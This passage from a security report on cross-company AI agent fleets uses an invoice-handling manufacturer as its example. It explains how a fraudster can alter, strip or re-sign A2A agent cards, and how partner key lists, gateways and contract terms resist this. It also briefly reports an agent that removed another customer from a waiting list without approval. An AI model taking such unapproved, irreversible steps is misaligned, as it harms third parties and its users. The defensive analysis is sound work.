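A signature lets the manufacturer detect a changed card. The supplier's software puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and no extra spaces, so the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key. The manufacturer's software rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the connection address.

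The protection depends on what the manufacturer does with unsigned cards and unknown keys. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* says that operators may sign their cards and that clients should verify signatures when present. If a client does only this, a fraudster can alter a card and delete its signature. Signing the altered card with the fraudster's own key may also work, because a signature can include an address for downloading the key, and a client that accepts unknown keys will download it from there.

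| What the fraudster does | Client that checks any signature it finds | Client that requires a key from its own partner list |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the connection address | Rejects the card | Rejects the card |
| Also deletes the signature | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Signs the changed card with a different key | Accepts it if it downloads the key from the fraudster's address | Rejects it |
| Steals the supplier's signing key | Accepts it | Accepts it until someone removes the key from the list |
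| Hijacks the supplier's real agent | Accepts the genuine card | Accepts the genuine card |

The Agentic AI Foundation and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) both describe signed cards as providing "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare says, more carefully, that signing protects the card's integrity but doesn't establish identity. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed this exact card. To know that the holder is its steel supplier, the manufacturer has to rely on how it obtained the key. It could exchange keys with the supplier when they sign the supply contract and confirm them by phone, as it does with bank accounts.

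Even a genuine card is text from outside the company, so the coordinator shouldn't plan its work from the supplier's description. Instead, an employee can enter the connection address, the key and the permitted requests in the partner list. Manual entry is manageable for a hundred known suppliers, but it wouldn't work if agents had to find new trading partners by themselves.

The manufacturer also has to consider what its own card reveals. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft that was due to expire in September, criticizes cards for exposing all of an agent's capabilities to anyone who looks. A fraudster could use a card to find out that an agent accepts changes of bank details. A2A lets a company publish a short card and serve a fuller one only to callers who have logged in.

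### Passing authority across the border

Suppose the supplier billed for 12 tonnes of steel and the manufacturer recorded 11. The supplier's agent needs to see the warehouse record. In version 1.0 of A2A, an agent that lacks a credential or a person's approval can mark the task as "authorization required" and explain what it needs. The coordinator passes the request to the clerk.

Ghumare describes three rules that limit what happens next:

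- Marking the task doesn't authorise anything by itself.
- A credential granted for one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task.
- Credentials should travel over a separate channel, because every agent in the chain can read those sent inside A2A messages.

The clerk could issue the supplier's agent a token that opens one delivery record for five minutes, but it would usually be safer to send the relevant line of the record instead. The supplier then receives "11 tonnes" and the delivery date, and the manufacturer doesn't have to revoke any access afterwards, though it still can't take back the information.

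If the manufacturer issues a token, it should work only at the manufacturer's own gateway, which can refuse it as soon as the clerk cancels it. A2A includes a command to cancel a task, but the manufacturer can't see whether the supplier's agent, or any other agent it has brought in, has stopped. Only the supplier can cancel a token it issued to the coordinator.

Companies need a separate arrangement for stolen signing keys. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* leaves the handling of revoked keys and cards to each operator's trust policy. If the manufacturer updates its list of suppliers' keys at midnight and the supplier withdraws a stolen key at 10:00, the manufacturer will trust the thief's cards for another 14 hours. The supplier could shorten that time by notifying the gateway's operators directly.

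Companies also need to prepare for repeated messages, because A2A requires agents to try to deliver a notification at least once and allows duplicates. If "dispute settled, pay 6,900 euros" arrives twice, the gateway has to check its list of paid invoices and block the second payment.

### Who answers for a loss

Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent settle a 7,400-euro invoice for 7,100 euros, and the supplier later says its agent had no right to grant the discount. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol can record the task and the messages, but it doesn't determine whether the agreement is binding.

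OpenAI says that the person or organisation that deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This is a sensible assumption for planning, but it isn't a statement of law, and it suits a company that sells models to deployers. It also doesn't divide a loss between two companies that have each deployed an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risks in their policies. Since one company's policy doesn't bind another, the manufacturer should put these points in the supply contract:

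- the largest discount or credit each agent may agree to
- whether an agreement counts before a person confirms it
- whose records decide a disagreement
- how soon each company must report a hijacked agent or stolen key
- who pays for losses before and after that report

Allowing agents to make binding agreements is the hardest choice to reverse at this stage, because a supplier may ship goods because of one. The manufacturer could require the clerk to confirm agreements for the first year, then use that year's disputes to set the limits.

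A contract between two companies doesn't protect anyone else. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The other customer presumably had no agreement with the user about who should remedy the harm.

### What companies use so far

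The A2A specification includes card signing, authorization requests and cancellation, but that doesn't show how many companies use them. According to *Card Signing*, from the agent-building framework AG2, developers have to switch on signing and signature checking separately. The trimmed card in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* has five fields, none of them for a signature or a login method.

A2A also has no standard registry of agents. In April, the Linux Foundation was still planning work on a registry and on security practices. Companies must therefore choose which catalogues to trust, and the six agencies warn that attackers may publish malicious agents under names similar to legitimate ones.

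The Agentic AI Foundation reports several uses in production. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect to phone makers' assistants in this way, letting people start messages and calls through them. These links cross company boundaries, but a person asks for each message or call, which is not the case in a fleet that settles invoices overnight. More than 150 organisations support A2A, though their support may range from endorsing it to running it every day. The two foundations' announcements are evidence of adoption but not of security, because they give no figures for blocked attacks, incidents or losses.

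AI developers give better first-hand accounts of changing controls, such as Anthropic's figures for its automated check and OpenAI's report on its agents' message board. Neither company was running a fleet like the manufacturer's, but the failure of OpenAI's first fix suggests that a company should test a new boundary before relying on it.

### What official guidance says about stages

The six agencies' guidance (NSA, 2026; CISA, 2026) recommends phased deployment, in which an organisation gradually gives agents more access and autonomy and takes both back after failures. It doesn't define the phases or specify how much evidence an agent needs to move from one to the next.

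The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is hard to reconcile with their advice on approving high-stakes actions. They may mean that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks, and that the rest of the guidance is for those that later go further. The guidance's conclusion partly supports this reading, because it recommends starting with low-risk tasks and prioritising reversibility over efficiency until standards and tests mature. However, it does not explain how to tell when the standards and tests have matured.

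Under the strict reading, even the drafting assistant is a borderline case, since invoices contain bank details.

The Australian Signals Directorate hasn't become noticeably more permissive since then. It later advised organисations using agents for cyber defence to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. In August, it repeated the advice about low-risk tasks, this time to individuals.

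NIST plans something closer to a checklist. In August 2025, it published a concept paper for AI overlays, which adapt sets of controls from SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to particular uses. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, an overlay specifies the controls fully and adds guidance.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, lists five use cases, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. The agent overlays still appear there only as proposals, so companies can't yet take their controls for agents from them. The draft available for download is an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. The separate use cases support treating the move from one agent to several as a change that needs different controls.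 None of the five titles mentions agents from different companies, though the multi-agent overlay may still cover them.

### What to build first

A company should build a control early if it can't recreate the control's output later, as with logs, or if other systems will come to depend on the control's absence, as with separate identities for agents.

With complete logs from the start, the payer could take just three months to collect the 3,000 clean invoices it needs for its highest level. If the logs start in the seventh month, the first 6,000 invoices don't count, and the payer can't qualify until the end of the ninth month. OpenAI also used old logs to find the Medicare intrusion weeks after it happened.

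Giving agents separate identities becomes harder as the fleet grows. If 200 agents share a key that opens four systems, there are 800 possible pairings of agent and system. The access logs record the same key for every agent, so an engineer can't tell from them which agents need which systems. The engineer could remove access that seems unused and learn at the end of the quarter that one agent needed it.

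The inventory is the easiest of the three to start. It can be a spreadsheet, as long as someone adds each agent when a team creates it. Reconstructing it later requires asking every department what it has built, and some of the people who built the agents will have left.

The payment gateway and a tested way to stop the agent can wait while the agent only drafts, because the manufacturer could add them later without much extra cost. Both need to be in place before the first automated payment, which is dangerous without them.

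Several other controls can wait until they apply. There are no delegation chains until the company has a second agent, and behavioural baselines can be measured only over a period of normal work. The manufacturer doesn't have to verify agent cards until it connects to another company's agents.

Waiting to connect to partners can save work when standards are changing. According to Ghumare, A2A 1.0 broke every program that parsed the previous version's messages, and the JavaScript toolkit for 1.0 reached general release four months after the specification. A company that connected early had to redo part of the work.

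### The case against early controls

Early controls can delay useful work and push staff towards tools the company doesn't know about. OpenAI makes this argument without data, though the AWS interviews with executives provide some support.

The delay can also lead to the kind of data leak the security review is meant to prevent. Suppose the drafting assistant would save the clerk an hour a day, but it has to wait eight weeks for the review. The company loses 40 hours of the clerk's time. If the clerk meanwhile pastes invoices into a private chatbot account, the suppliers' bank details go to a provider the company didn't choose, and the company has no log of it.

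This is a good argument against applying every control to every pilot, but a much weaker one against requiring an inventory entry, a separate identity and basic logs. A company can provide those as a ready-made package for new projects. If registering an assistant takes ten minutes and comes with working access to the mailbox, the approved route may be quicker than using the private account. OpenAI also recommends telling operators which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. A clerk who sees "this account isn't on file; phone the supplier" has less reason to look for a way around the gateway than one who sees "access denied".

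The argument is weakest for payments. If a payment agent would save the clerk the same hour a day, the manufacturer loses 40 hours of the clerk's time by waiting eight weeks for it, but an agent without a supplier list could send 600,000 euros to a stranger. The controls should therefore get stricter when an agent gains the power to act, while the manufacturer can keep the drafting stage easy to enter.

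The table shows how the invoice fleet's controls change from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Trust boundary that moves | Control that becomes necessary | Control that stops working | Decision that is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that drafts | Between the supplier's invoice and the clerk | Inventory, logs, automatic comparison of bank accounts | The clerk's eye for forgeries | Which data to send to the model's provider |
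| One agent that acts with approval | Between the clerk and the bank | Separate identity, a gateway that releases only the approved payment, a tested way to stop the agent | The bank's check that a person is present | Which credential the agent uses |
| Fleet that acts within limits | Between agents inside the company | Tokens for single tasks, running totals, restricted links | Approval of every payment; reviews of one agent at a time | Moving the clerk to other work |
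| Fleet that deals with suppliers' agents | Between companies | Partner list with confirmed keys, limits enforced on the manufacturer's side, contract terms for losses | Version checks and the stop button, for the supplier's agents | Letting agents make binding agreements |
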